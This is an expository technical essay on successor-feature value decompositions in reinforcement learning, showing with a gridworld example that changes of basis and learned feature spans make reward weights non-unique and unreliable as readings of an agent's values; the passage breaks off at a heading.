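# Successor-feature value decompositions: why they are not unique, which rewards they miss, and what they show about an agent's values

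## Value functions split into predicted features and reward weights

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns which actions to choose using a numerical signal called reward. Much of the field relies on a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. Successor features split this function into two factors, a prediction of what the agent will encounter (so many apples, so much poison) and a list of weights that turns those encounters into reward. Multiplying the two gives the value.

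The split came from work on reusing learned skills, and it works well for that. The weights also look like a list of likes and dislikes, and several researchers have read them as a description of what an agent wants, which would make a trained system's value function much easier to interpret. Whether that reading is correct depends on some linear algebra, which requires a few definitions.

### The decision problem

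The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: in each state it assigns a probability to each action. Reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as reward now, and the sum of all rewards, discounted in this way, is the return. The Q-function of a policy is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π ever after:

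Q^π(s, a) = E^π[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

Here E^π stands for the average over everything that can happen under π.

A gridworld, a toy environment made of cells, illustrates this. It has three cells in a row, with the agent in the middle one. The left cell is an orchard, where the agent eats an apple at every step. The right cell is a thicket, where it eats either an apple or a poisonous berry at every step. Once the agent enters either cell, it cannot leave. It also eats one poisonous berry when it moves left and one apple when it moves right. An apple gives a reward of 1, a poisonous berry gives −1, and γ is 3/4. In the thicket, a careless policy π eats an apple with probability 1/3 and a poisonous berry with probability 2/3.

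Going left gives a reward of −1 immediately and 1 at every later step. After discounting, the later rewards sum to 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 3, so Q = −1 + 3 = 2. Going right gives 1 immediately and an average of −1/3 at each later step. After discounting, those later rewards sum to −1, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Under this policy, left is the better move even though its immediate reward is lower.

### From linear rewards to linear values

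Suppose now that somebody keeps separate counts of apples and poison. The base features φ(s, a) are a vector of d numbers that depend on the state and action. In the gridworld d is 2, and φ = (apple, poison) equals (1, 0) on a step where the agent eats an apple and (0, 1) on a step where it eats poison. The key assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of these features:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw

The weight vector w has one entry per base feature, and φᵀw is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. For the gridworld, w = (1, −1).

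From this assumption Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a matching split of the Q-function. Start from the definition of Q^π above and replace every reward by its weighted sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E^π[ φ(s₀, a₀)ᵀw + γ φ(s₁, a₁)ᵀw + γ² φ(s₂, a₂)ᵀw + … ]

The vector w is the same at every step and does not depend on chance, so it can come out of the sum and out of the average:

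Q^π(s, a) = E^π[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]ᵀ w

What remains in the brackets is the vector of successor features, ψ^π(s, a), and therefore

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw

Each entry of ψ^π is the expected discounted total of one base feature. In the gridworld, going left has ψ = (3, 1) because the agent gets one dose of poison immediately, then apples with a discounted total of 3. Going right has ψ = (2, 2) because the agent gets one apple immediately, then discounted totals of 1 for apples and 2 for poison in the thicket. The dot product with the reward weights (1, −1) recovers Q = 2 for left and Q = 0 for right.

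Assuming a linear reward is not restrictive if we can choose the features freely. Barreto and colleagues point out that the reward itself can be one of the features, and then that single feature with a weight of 1 is enough. The assumption can become restrictive when the features are fixed and must also represent other rewards.

Successor features obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, of the same form as the one for Q-functions:

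ψ^π(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ ψ^π(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π picks there. The base features stand where the reward normally stands, so any method that learns value functions can learn ψ^π too, one entry at a time. The gridworld has only five pairs of state and action, and the recursion fills in all of them.

| State and action | φ (apple, poison) | ψ^π | Q^π with w = (1, −1) |
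|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Start, go right | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Orchard, eat apple | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Thicket, eat apple | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Thicket, eat poison | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | −2 |

For "go left", for instance, the recursion reads (0, 1) + 3/4 × (4, 0) = (3, 1).

When the pairs are finite in number, the whole table fits into one matrix equation. Let Φ be the matrix with one row of base features per state-action pair, Ψ the matrix of successor features with the same layout, and P^π the square matrix whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next, p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′). The Bellman equation becomes Ψ = Φ + γP^πΨ. Collecting the terms in Ψ on one side gives (I − γP^π)Ψ = Φ, where I is the identity matrix, and so

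Ψ = (I − γP^π)⁻¹Φ

The inverse exists because each row of P^π adds up to 1 and γ is below 1. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) follows the same steps for the case where every state has its own feature. In *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) write the inverse as the series I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …. Each term gives the discounted probabilities of where the agent will be one step later than in the previous term, so the sum gives the expected discounted visits to each state. The environment's dynamics and the policy thus enter Ψ through P^π, the choice of features enters through Φ, and w does not appear.

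*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) starts counting at the next state instead of the current one, which puts an extra transition matrix in front of the inverse, but the decomposition works the same way.

### What the split was for

The idea goes back to the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. It describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. This is the case where φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 for the state the agent occupies and 0 elsewhere. Dayan had a different purpose, which was to let what an agent learns about one state carry over to states with similar successors. Machado and colleagues give the example of two places on either side of a wall, which may be close on the map but many steps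 apart. The successor representation treats them as far apart.

The successor representation is also a useful compromise between two older kinds of method. An agent with a model of its environment can simulate the consequences of a new reward, but simulation is slow. An agent that stores only Q-values acts quickly but has to relearn many of them when rewards or the environment change. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as nearly as quick as stored values and, when rewards change, nearly as flexible as a model. It adapts less easily to changes in the environment, such as a new wall, because they make many of its stored predictions wrong.

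Barreto and colleagues replaced states with features, which extended the idea to continuous environments, and focused on transfer between tasks. In their setting the environment stays fixed and a task is a weight vector. Once an agent has stored ψ^π, it can evaluate π on a new task by finding the new w with an ordinary regression of observed rewards on base features. Suppose the designer of the gridworld changes the reward for poison from −1 to 2, so that w = (1, 2). The stored successor features now give 3 + 2 = 5 for going left and 2 + 4 = 6 for going right, so the agent switches direction without relearning anything about orchards or thickets. However, these are still the values of the old policy. With the new reward, a better policy would eat only poison in the thicket, which would make going right worth 7.

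Generalized policy improvement narrows that gap by using several stored policies at once. For a new w, the agent computes ψᵀw for every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Carvalho and colleagues give the example of an agent that can open a fridge and open a drawer, with features for apple, milk, fork and knife. When asked for milk, the agent puts its weight on the milk feature, and the fridge policy has the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that a policy built this way does at least as well as each stored policy from every state, minus a penalty of 2ε/(1 − γ) if the stored values are off by as much as ε. It can also do better than all of them, because it can follow different policies in different states. Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. The bound grows with the distance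 between the new weight vector and the nearest one for which the agent has already computed a policy.

In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent had to move through four rooms and pick up objects of three classes, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over a sequence of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned on average more than twice the return of a competing method that also reuses old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. Some successor-feature agents received exact base features, while others learned their own from the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features seemed to reach a good level sooner. Barreto's team suggests that this is because learned features are active almost everywhere and so provide a denser training signal. If so, the features that help an agent most may not be the ones a person would think to name.

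Forward-backward representations learn both factors. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from the expected discounted number of visits to each pair (s′, a′) after the agent starts at (s, a). Multiplying these visits by the rewards and summing gives Q. They train a forward function F(s, a, z) and a backward function B(s′, a′) so that FᵀB matches the visits divided by ρ(s′, a′), the frequency of (s′, a′) in the training data. The vector z is a policy index: policy z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Training needs no rewards. When given a reward function, the agent averages r(s, a)B(s, a) over the data and uses the resulting vector z both as the index of the policy to follow and as the weights in Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz. If the factorization is exact, this policy is greedy with respect to its own Q-function and therefore optimal.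 An exact factorization can require as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so in practice F and B are approximations. If B is fixed and only F is trained, the method behaves much like successor features with B as the base features. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, place forward-backward representations alongside universal successor features, which also take the policy index as a network input but rely on features φ chosen or trained separately.

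### Reading the weights as values

Barreto and colleagues compare w to the agent's taste, giving the example of an animal whose weights on food and water shift as it gets hungry or thirsty. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) likewise describes each entry of w as a "preference" towards a feature, and Carvalho and colleagues speak of feature preferences. Such language does little harm when a designer has chosen the features and specified the weights.

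How we interpret the weights matters more when they are fitted to behaviour. In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) train a system on the actions of other agents whose rewards it cannot see. The system learns base features that all the agents share, plus successor features and a weight vector for each agent. They interpret the direction of an agent's weight vector as its goal, since it shows how rewarding the agent finds each feature relative to the others, and the vector's length as how greedily the agent pursues that goal. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) likewise fits successor features and a "preference vector" to an expert's demonstrations to infer the expert's goal.

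In the gridworld, the same inference would be that the agent disvalues poison because the weight on poison is −1. But weights can represent other things, even if the inference seems safe here because the example began with a reward of −1 for poison. In one example from Barreto and colleagues, the weights are the market prices of goods that an agent produces, and those prices are facts about the market, whatever the agent wants. In another, an entry also reflects how available a feature is.

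Three further obstacles are mathematical. First, many pairs of successor features and weights have the same product, so another pair with a different number in place of the −1 can give exactly Q = 2 and Q = 0. Second, some rewards, such as a bonus for apples from the orchard but not for apples from the thicket, are not a weighted sum of apple and poison counts, so any w over those two features leaves them out or distorts them. Third, the count (2, 2) for going right is based on a policy that mostly eats poison in the thicket. Under a policy that ate only apples there, the count would be (4, 0), and going right would be worth 4 instead of 0, with w still at (1, −1).

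## Changing the basis without changing any value

If the designer of the gridworld counts poison in half-berries instead of whole ones, the second base feature doubles, and its weight has to go from −1 to −1/2 to keep every reward the same. The agent still minds poison as much as before, because only the unit of measurement has changed. A designer can also mix features together, which can flip the sign of a weight.

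### Why every invertible matrix works

Let A be any d × d matrix that has an inverse. A change of basis replaces the base features and the weights with

φ′ = Aφ and w′ = A⁻ᵀw

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed (its rows written as columns). In the half-berry example, A has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Transposing a product reverses its order, so (Aφ)ᵀ = φᵀAᵀ, and the reward comes out as before:

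φ′ᵀw′ = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = φᵀw

The successor features are an average of discounted sums of base features. A fixed matrix can come out of the sum and the average, just as w did in the original derivation:

ψ′ = E^π[ Aφ(s₀, a₀) + γAφ(s₁, a₁) + … ] = Aψ

The Q-function therefore stays the same too:

ψ′ᵀw′ = ψᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = ψᵀw

An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value chooses the same action in both bases. So does an agent that uses generalized policy improvement, since the same A multiplies the successor features of every stored policy.

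In matrix form, Φ becomes ΦAᵀ, and Ψ becomes (I − γP^π)⁻¹ΦAᵀ = ΨAᵀ. The environment and the policy act on Φ from the left and A acts from the right, so using a richer environment or trying other policies does not help identify A. An observer who sees only states, actions and rewards gets identical predictions from every basis.

All this holds for exact successor features. In practice an agent learns ψ by reducing errors, and if it sums squared errors over the entries of ψ, changing the basis changes how much each error counts and can lead to a somewhat different approximation. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) avoid this by training only the product of ψ with the weights, whose error is the same in every basis. They did so for a different reason, that an agent needs only this product to choose actions, and they found that it improves performance.

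### A poison detector with a positive weight

For the gridworld, take

A = [[1, −2], [0, 1]]

The first new feature is apple − 2 × poison, and the second is still poison. The inverse of A is [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. Multiplying its transpose, [[1, 0], [2, 1]], by the old weights (1, −1) gives w′ = (1, 1), so the weight on poison changes from −1 to +1.

| State and action | φ′ (apple − 2 × poison, poison) | ψ′ | Q^π with w′ = (1, 1) |
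|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Start, go right | (1, 0) | (−2, 2) | 0 |
| Orchard, eat apple | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Thicket, eat apple | (1, 0) | (−2, 2) | 0 |
| Thicket, eat poison | (−2, 1) | (−5, 3) | −2 |

The last column is the same as in the original table. Going left is still worth 2 and going right is still worth 0. A poisonous berry still earns −1, now as −2 from the first feature plus 1 from the second.

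The negative and positive weights on poison are both correct, because the two bases hold different features fixed. As in any regression, a weight is the change in reward when one feature rises by 1 and the others stay fixed. In the original basis, that means one more poisonous berry and the same number of apples, which lowers the reward by 1. In the new basis, apple − 2 × poison has to stay fixed, so each extra poisonous berry must come with two extra apples, which together raise the reward by 2 − 1 = 1.

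This makes it hard to read the signs of weights as likes and dislikes. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest thinking of features as notable events that may be desirable or undesirable to the agent. Eating poison is such an event, and the same detector registers it in both bases, but the sign of its weight depends on what the other feature is. We would therefore need to know all the features to interpret the weight of any one of them.

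The 2 in A was arbitrary. If the first feature is apple − c × poison, the weight on poison is c − 1. With c = 1 the weight is 0, and a reader might conclude that the agent is indifferent to poison. With c = 101 it is 100. The effect of deleting the weight also depends on the basis. Without it, a poisonous berry earns 0 in the original basis and −2 in the basis with c = 2.

If the other features may change too, a change of basis can turn a single task's nonzero weight vector w into any other nonzero vector, because for any two nonzero vectors there is an invertible matrix that maps one to the other. Without knowing the features, we can learn from the entries of w only whether the reward is zero everywhere.

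### Several tasks at once

When an agent has several tasks, a change of basis must multiply all of their weight vectors by the same matrix A⁻ᵀ, which preserves linear relations between them. If one task's weight vector is the sum of two others, or three times another, that remains true in every basis. But a change of basis can turn any linearly independent set of weight vectors into any other linearly independent set of the same size.

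Barreto, Borsa and colleagues used this freedom to avoid having to discover good features. They trained agents with the rewards of a few base tasks as the features, and they justify this with a change of basis. Suppose that d tasks have linearly independent weight vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix W. The rewards of the d tasks are then Wφ. Because W is invertible, any task that φ can describe can also be described with these rewards, using new weights. One benefit is that each successor feature becomes an ordinary Q-function, the value of the current policy on one of the base tasks.

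In the gridworld, the original task has weights (1, −1), and the later one, in which the designer set the reward for poison to 2, has weights (1, 2). If we use the two tasks' rewards as the features, an apple has features (1, 1) and a poisonous berry has (−1, 2). The first task then has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). Each task appears to involve only one thing, whatever the designer had in mind, because the features were built from the tasks' rewards.

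### When the weights also choose the policy

In forward-backward representations the vector z is both the weights and the policy index, so a change of basis has to handle both uses.

Touati and Ollivier show how to do this in Remark 7 of their paper. For any invertible d × d matrix C, define

B′(s, a) = CB(s, a) and F′(s, a, z) = (Cᵀ)⁻¹F(s, a, C⁻¹z)

Since the index is the average of r(s, a)B(s, a) over the data, the agent now gets z′ = Cz instead of z. When it feeds z′ into F′, the inner C⁻¹ turns z′ back into z, and F receives the index it was trained on. The two outer factors then cancel as before:

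F′(s, a, z′)ᵀz′ = F(s, a, z)ᵀC⁻¹Cz = F(s, a, z)ᵀz

Each reward function leads to the same policy and the same estimated Q-values as before the change of basis. The policy with index z in the old system has index Cz in the new one.

The inner C⁻¹ is easy to forget, but without it F would receive Cz, which is the index of some other policy in the old coordinates. The agent would then multiply that policy's successor features by the weights for the reward it was given, and the result would generally be the value of the wrong policy.

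An example from Touati and Ollivier's paper shows that the entries of an index mean little on their own. Twelve states form a ring, and at each step the agent can move one place either way or stay put. B(s) is the point on a circle at s twelfths of a full turn, and F(s, a) is the point of the state where action a leads. To reach a target state, the agent uses the target's point as its index. The product FᵀB is the cosine of the angle between the next state's point and the target's point, so the best action is the one that brings the agent closest to the target. The index for reaching state 3, a quarter of the way round, is (0, 1). If the whole circle is rotated by a quarter turn, this index becomes (−1, 0). The angles between points don't change, so the agent takes the same route to state 3. The second entry can't be read as an interest in state 3, because it is 0 after the rotation.

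Touati and Ollivier conclude that exact solutions are never unique. Their algorithm includes an extra training term that keeps the entries of B orthonormal, which rules out stretching but permits rotations. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier also use this term, and note that without it training could scale F up and B down, because only the product FᵀB is fixed.

The same three researchers show that F contains the successor features of the base features (E_ρ[BBᵀ])⁻¹B, where E_ρ is the average over the training data, and that z is the corresponding weight vector. Replacing B with CB multiplies these base features by (Cᵀ)⁻¹, so Remark 7 describes the ordinary change of basis with A = (Cᵀ)⁻¹, together with a new label for each policy.

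### What depends only on the span

The span of the base features is the set of all reward functions that can be written as a weighted sum of them. In the gridworld, it contains every reward function that gives a fixed reward for an apple and a fixed reward for poison. Changing the basis does not change the span, because any weighted sum of the new features is also a weighted sum of the old ones, and vice versa.

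Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, states the consequence: the Q-functions and policies that an agent recovers from successor features depend only on the span. His agents find the weights for a new reward function by regression, with the formula

w = C_ρ⁻¹E_ρ[rφ], where C_ρ = E_ρ[φφᵀ]

Here E_ρ[rφ] measures how strongly each feature goes together with the reward in the data, and the d × d matrix C_ρ corrects for features that go together with each other. (C_ρ has nothing to do with the C of Remark 7, which could be any invertible matrix.) If φ becomes Aφ, then C_ρ becomes AC_ρAᵀ and E_ρ[rφ] becomes AE_ρ[rφ]. Substituting these gives

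w′ = A⁻ᵀC_ρ⁻¹A⁻¹AE_ρ[rφ] = A⁻ᵀw

The regression thus produces the compensating weights itself, so a positive weight on poison can arise without anyone altering a finished agent. An agent whose features are apple − 2 × poison and poison will learn the weights (1, 1) from observed rewards, and its regression will fit exactly as well as one that learns (1, −1) for the features apple and poison.

Conversely, if two sets of linearly independent features have the same span, each feature in one set is a weighted sum of the features in the other. These weights form a matrix A, which is invertible because the features in the second set are also weighted sums of those in the first. A change of basis is therefore the only possible ambiguity when the span is fixed, but learned features can also differ in their span.

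Ollivier wanted to find the features that give the best average performance on tasks nobody has specified yet. The ambiguity helps him, because he can choose whichever basis makes the algebra simplest. It is a problem only when we try to interpret individual entries. The table below sorts the quantities for the gridworld. Two rows describe the second task, with weights (1, 2) in the original basis, and one describes a task that rewards only apples. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

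| Quantity | Features (apple, poison) | Features (apple − 2 × poison, poison) | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for an apple and for poison | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | yes |
| Q for going left and going right | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | yes |
| Span | one amount per apple, one per poisonous berry | the same | yes |
| Rank (number of linearly independent features) | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Sign of the weight on poison | negative | positive | no |
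| Length of the weight vector, second task | 2.24 | 4.12 | no |
| Weights for a task that rewards only apples | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | no |
| Cosine similarity between the weights of the first and second tasks | −0.32 | 0.86 | no |

The first row is the reward readout, φᵀw. It is the same in both bases, even though the entries of w change, because the transformations of φ and w cancel at every state and action. The apples-only row shows sparsity, the number of zeros in a weight vector. The zero in the original basis correctly suggests that poison does not matter to that task, but it becomes a 2 in the other basis to cancel the penalty built into the first feature.

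Changing the basis doesn't change a matrix's rank, so some requirements can be stated without choosing a basis. For example, *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward representation of a finite environment needs a B whose rank equals the number of state-action pairs. Whether B meets that condition doesn't depend on the basis.

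*PsiPhi-Learning*, by Filos and colleagues, interprets the direction of w as an agent's goal and its length as the agent's greediness, but both depend on the basis. Because all the agents in the system share one set of features, some comparisons between them hold in every basis, such as one weight vector being three times another. If two vectors point in different directions, which one is longer can depend on the basis.

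### Comparing two tasks

The cosine between two tasks' weight vectors also depends on the basis, even though it compares whole vectors rather than single entries. In the last row of the table, the gridworld's two tasks look mildly opposed in the original basis and very similar in the other. If we use the two rewards as features, the tasks' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0 and they look unrelated.

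The same thing happens in recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item as the product of two learned vectors, one for the user and one for the item. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that under one common training objective, stretching an entry of every user vector and shrinking the matching entry of every item vector to compensate changes no predictions. For a model of full rank, they found a rescaling that makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly 0. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, and found that three rescalings of the same model gave very different item similarities. One remedy they propose is to multiply the factors back together and compare the results, which for successor features would mean comparing reward readouts.

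*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings (2019)* describes a mismatch for word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Any invertible transformation leaves the training objective unchanged, but researchers usually evaluate the vectors by their cosines, which stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in small image classifiers. ("Gauge freedom" is the physicist's term for a choice of coordinates that has no observable effect.) He multiplied the activations of a network's last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and corrected the next layer's weights to match. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of images changed by 0.13 on average in a network trained on handwritten digits and by 0.05 in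 one trained on photographs. In both networks, an image typically lost one or two of its ten nearest neighbours. The algebra guarantees that the cosine can change, but the size of the change depends on the matrix Cain chose. The experiment therefore shows that the cosine can change by this much, but gives little evidence about how far two separately trained networks would differ.

There is a similarity that does not change with the basis. Take the rewards r₁ = φᵀw₁ and r₂ = φᵀw₂ for two tasks, multiply them at each state-action pair, and average over the data:

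E_ρ[r₁r₂] = E_ρ[w₁ᵀφφᵀw₂] = w₁ᵀC_ρw₂

The left side contains only rewards, so it cannot depend on the basis. On the right side, a change of basis gives w₁ᵀA⁻¹ · AC_ρAᵀ · A⁻ᵀw₂, and the factors of A cancel. Dividing w₁ᵀC_ρw₂ by the square roots of w₁ᵀC_ρw₁ and w₂ᵀC_ρw₂ gives a number between −1 and 1, which is the cosine between the weights in a basis where C_ρ is the identity matrix. Ollivier changes to such a basis to simplify his proofs, and Cain describes the corresponding step for network activations, called whitening, as one choice of basis among many.

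This similarity does depend on ρ, the data distribution. In the gridworld, suppose the agent eats an apple on a share p of the steps in the data and poison on the rest. The product of the two rewards is 1 × 1 = 1 for an apple and −1 × 2 = −2 for poison, so the average is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2. If the data come mostly from the orchard and p is 0.9, the normalized similarity is 0.61. If they come mostly from poison-eating in the thicket and p is 0.1, it is −0.88. If the data contain no poison, it is 1, and the two tasks are indistinguishable even though one penalizes poison and the other rewards it.

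Ollivier gives two reasons for averaging over the training data anyway. The average can be estimated from samples, and it still makes sense when there are infinitely many states. Giving every possible state the same weight instead would count states that are irrelevant or could never occur.

The choice of similarity measure for the rewards also matters. Correlation, which subtracts each reward's average first, doesn't depend on the basis either. For the gridworld's two tasks, it is −1 whenever the data contain both apples and poison, because the first task gives more reward for apples and the second gives more for poison. With three or more kinds of food, the correlation would generally depend on ρ as well.

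## Further freedom when the features are learned

A change of basis is the only freedom left once the span of the features is fixed. But an agent that sees only camera images isn't given features such as counts of apples and poison. As Barreto and colleagues point out, somebody has to supply φ or the agent has to learn it. Learning φ includes learning its span, and a single Q-function does little to determine that span.

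### Working backwards from a Q-function

The usual derivation starts from base features and adds them up over time to get successor features. It also works in reverse. Take any function f that assigns d numbers to each state-action pair, and suppose that some weight vector w turns those numbers into the Q-function of a policy π:

f(s, a)ᵀw = Q^π(s, a)

Assume nothing else about f, and define the induced features

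φ_f(s, a) = f(s, a) − γE[f(s′, a′)]

Moving the last term to the other side gives f(s, a) = φ_f(s, a) + γE[f(s′, a′)], which is the Bellman equation for successor features with φ_f as the base features. When there are finitely many state-action pairs, this equation has only one solution, because I − γP^π is invertible. So f is the successor feature of φ_f under π.

The induced features also predict the reward, with the same w:

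φ_f(s, a)ᵀw = Q^π(s, a) − γE[Q^π(s′, a′)] = r(s, a)

The last step is the ordinary Bellman equation for Q^π, and r(s, a) is the expected reward.

In the gridworld, with the same w = (1, −1) and careless policy, the second entry of f can be any five numbers, such as 5, 1, 4, 0 and 6, as long as the first entry equals Q^π plus the second.

| State and action | f | Q^π = fᵀw | φ_f | Reward = φ_fᵀw |
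|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | (7, 5) | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Start, go right | (1, 1) | 0 | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| Orchard, eat apple | (8, 4) | 4 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Thicket, eat apple | (0, 0) | 0 | (−2, −3) | 1 |
| Thicket, eat poison | (4, 6) | −2 | (2, 3) | −1 |

An apple has features (2, 1) in the orchard and (−2, −3) in the thicket. A change of basis for the apple and poison counts would give every apple the same pair of numbers, so it cannot produce these features. The weights are still (1, −1), but the −1 now applies to a feature with no particular meaning.

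Deep Q-networks, the neural networks that many agents use to estimate Q-values, already have this structure because their last layer multiplies a vector of activations by a vector of weights. There is usually one output per action, with its own weights w_a on shared activations h(s). To write this as fᵀw, let f(s, a) be a long vector with h(s) in the block for action a and zeros elsewhere, and let w be all the w_a placed end to end. Any Q-network that matches Q^π exactly is therefore formally a successor-feature decomposition, even if its designers did not intend one. If the network is somewhat wrong, f is still the successor feature of φ_f, but φ_fᵀw equals the reward plus the network's Bellman error, which is the amount by which its estimate exceeds the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step.

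So the fact that an agent's value function factorizes in this way tells us nothing particular about that agent. The network never computes φ_f, and computing it requires knowing where each action leads and how π chooses the next one. When the reward changes, an agent with base features can find its new weights by regression, but an agent with only f cannot. Touati and colleagues similarly observe that, even in environments where one set of features can express the optimal Q-function of every reward as a weighted sum, there is no simple way to compute the weights from the reward.

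The difference may not show up during learning either. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* compares two agents that use the same fixed features and linear approximations. One learns Q-values directly, and the other learns successor features and multiplies them by w. If they start with the same value estimates and learn from the same experience, their estimates agree after every update. With ten features, the second agent stores a matrix of 100 numbers, but its value estimates depend only on ten weighted sums of them.

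Filos and colleagues use the reverse construction as a learning algorithm. They fit successor features and weights to each demonstrator's actions, then train φ to match ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′). With a single demonstrator they can set w = 1, so that ψ is the Q-function and φ is the reward. Their observer has even less information than the one above, because it sees actions and has to infer Q. In their model, a demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Adding the same number c(s) to every Q-value in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged, but it changes the induced reward by c(s) − γE[c(s′)], which is known as potential-based shaping. In the gridworld, adding 8 to both Q-values in the thicket raises the reward for anything eaten there by 8 − 6 = 2 and lowers the reward for going right by 6. A poisonous berry in the thicket then earns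 +1, although the model predicts the same behaviour. In their theorem, Filos and colleagues accordingly describe the recovered features as "potentially-shaped".

### Counting the factorizations

Suppose an environment has 100 state-action pairs and d is 10. Then f has 1,000 entries and w has 10. The condition fᵀw = Q^π gives one equation per pair, and these 100 equations are independent as long as w is not zero. The solutions therefore form a family of 1,010 − 100 = 910 dimensions. Changes of basis account for 100 of these, one for each entry in a 10 × 10 matrix.

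The other 810 dimensions come from the choice of span, which can be any ten-dimensional space of functions that contains Q^π. With N state-action pairs and d features, this choice has (d − 1)(N − d) dimensions. For the gridworld, with N = 5 and d = 2, the family has 7 dimensions, of which 4 come from changes of basis and 3 from the span. The span accounts for a larger share in larger environments. For a million pairs and 256 features, the family has about 255 million dimensions, of which 65,536 come from changes of basis.

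This count covers every solution of the equations, but training will not reach all of them, because a network of limited size cannot represent every f and the training procedure favours some of those it can represent. The solutions that training does reach can still differ in ways that matter. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with two 100-cell mazes that had different barriers and goals. In the first maze, the researchers learned one set of 50 features by fitting optimal Q-values and another by predicting rewards and successor features. They then reused each set unchanged in the second maze.

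Agents with the second set often found a nearly optimal route of at most 22 steps, and needed less data than an agent that learned about every cell separately. Agents with the value-based features almost always failed, reaching the 5,000-step limit. Features fitted only to Q-values tend to merge cells whose values are equal, such as two corners equally far from a goal. Merging them is harmless in the first maze, but in the second maze the two corners may need different actions.

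### Fixed features and unique weights

Once φ is fixed, the Q-function determines w uniquely if the entries of φ are linearly independent and the observer knows both φ and the successor features for all state-action pairs. Suppose two weight vectors w and v give the same Q-function, so that Ψw = Ψv. Since (I − γP^π)Ψ = Φ, multiplying both sides by I − γP^π gives Φw = Φv. The columns of Φ are linearly independent, so w = v.

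The observer can recover the weights without seeing any rewards. In the gridworld with the features apple and poison, the two Q-values at the start give the equations 3w₁ + w₂ = 2 and 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, whose only solution is (1, −1). But the observer needs successor features for the right policy and data that cover enough of the environment. If the data contain no case of eating poison, its weight can be anything.

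Linear independence is easy to violate by accident. The agent in the gridworld eats something at every step, so a designer might add a third feature, "meal", that is always 1. It equals apple + poison and adds nothing to the span. Now the weights

w = (1 + c, −1 + c, −c)

give the same rewards for every number c. With c = 2 they are (3, 1, −2), so the weight on poison is positive, and a poisonous berry still earns 1 − 2 = −1. The successor features for going left are (3, 1, 4), and multiplying them by these weights gives 9 + 1 − 8 = 2, as before. Here the environment, the policy, φ and ψ are all completely known, and w is still not unique. In general, the weights keep one free dimension for each redundant feature.

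When several weight vectors fit equally well, regression software commonly returns the shortest. For the gridworld's second task, which gives a reward of 1 for an apple and 2 for poison, that is (0, 1, 1). The weight on apples is zero because the weight on the meal feature already accounts for the apple's whole reward. Learned features are seldom exactly redundant, but nearly redundant ones cause a milder version of this problem, because a little noise in the rewards can change the weights a lot.

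### Constant features

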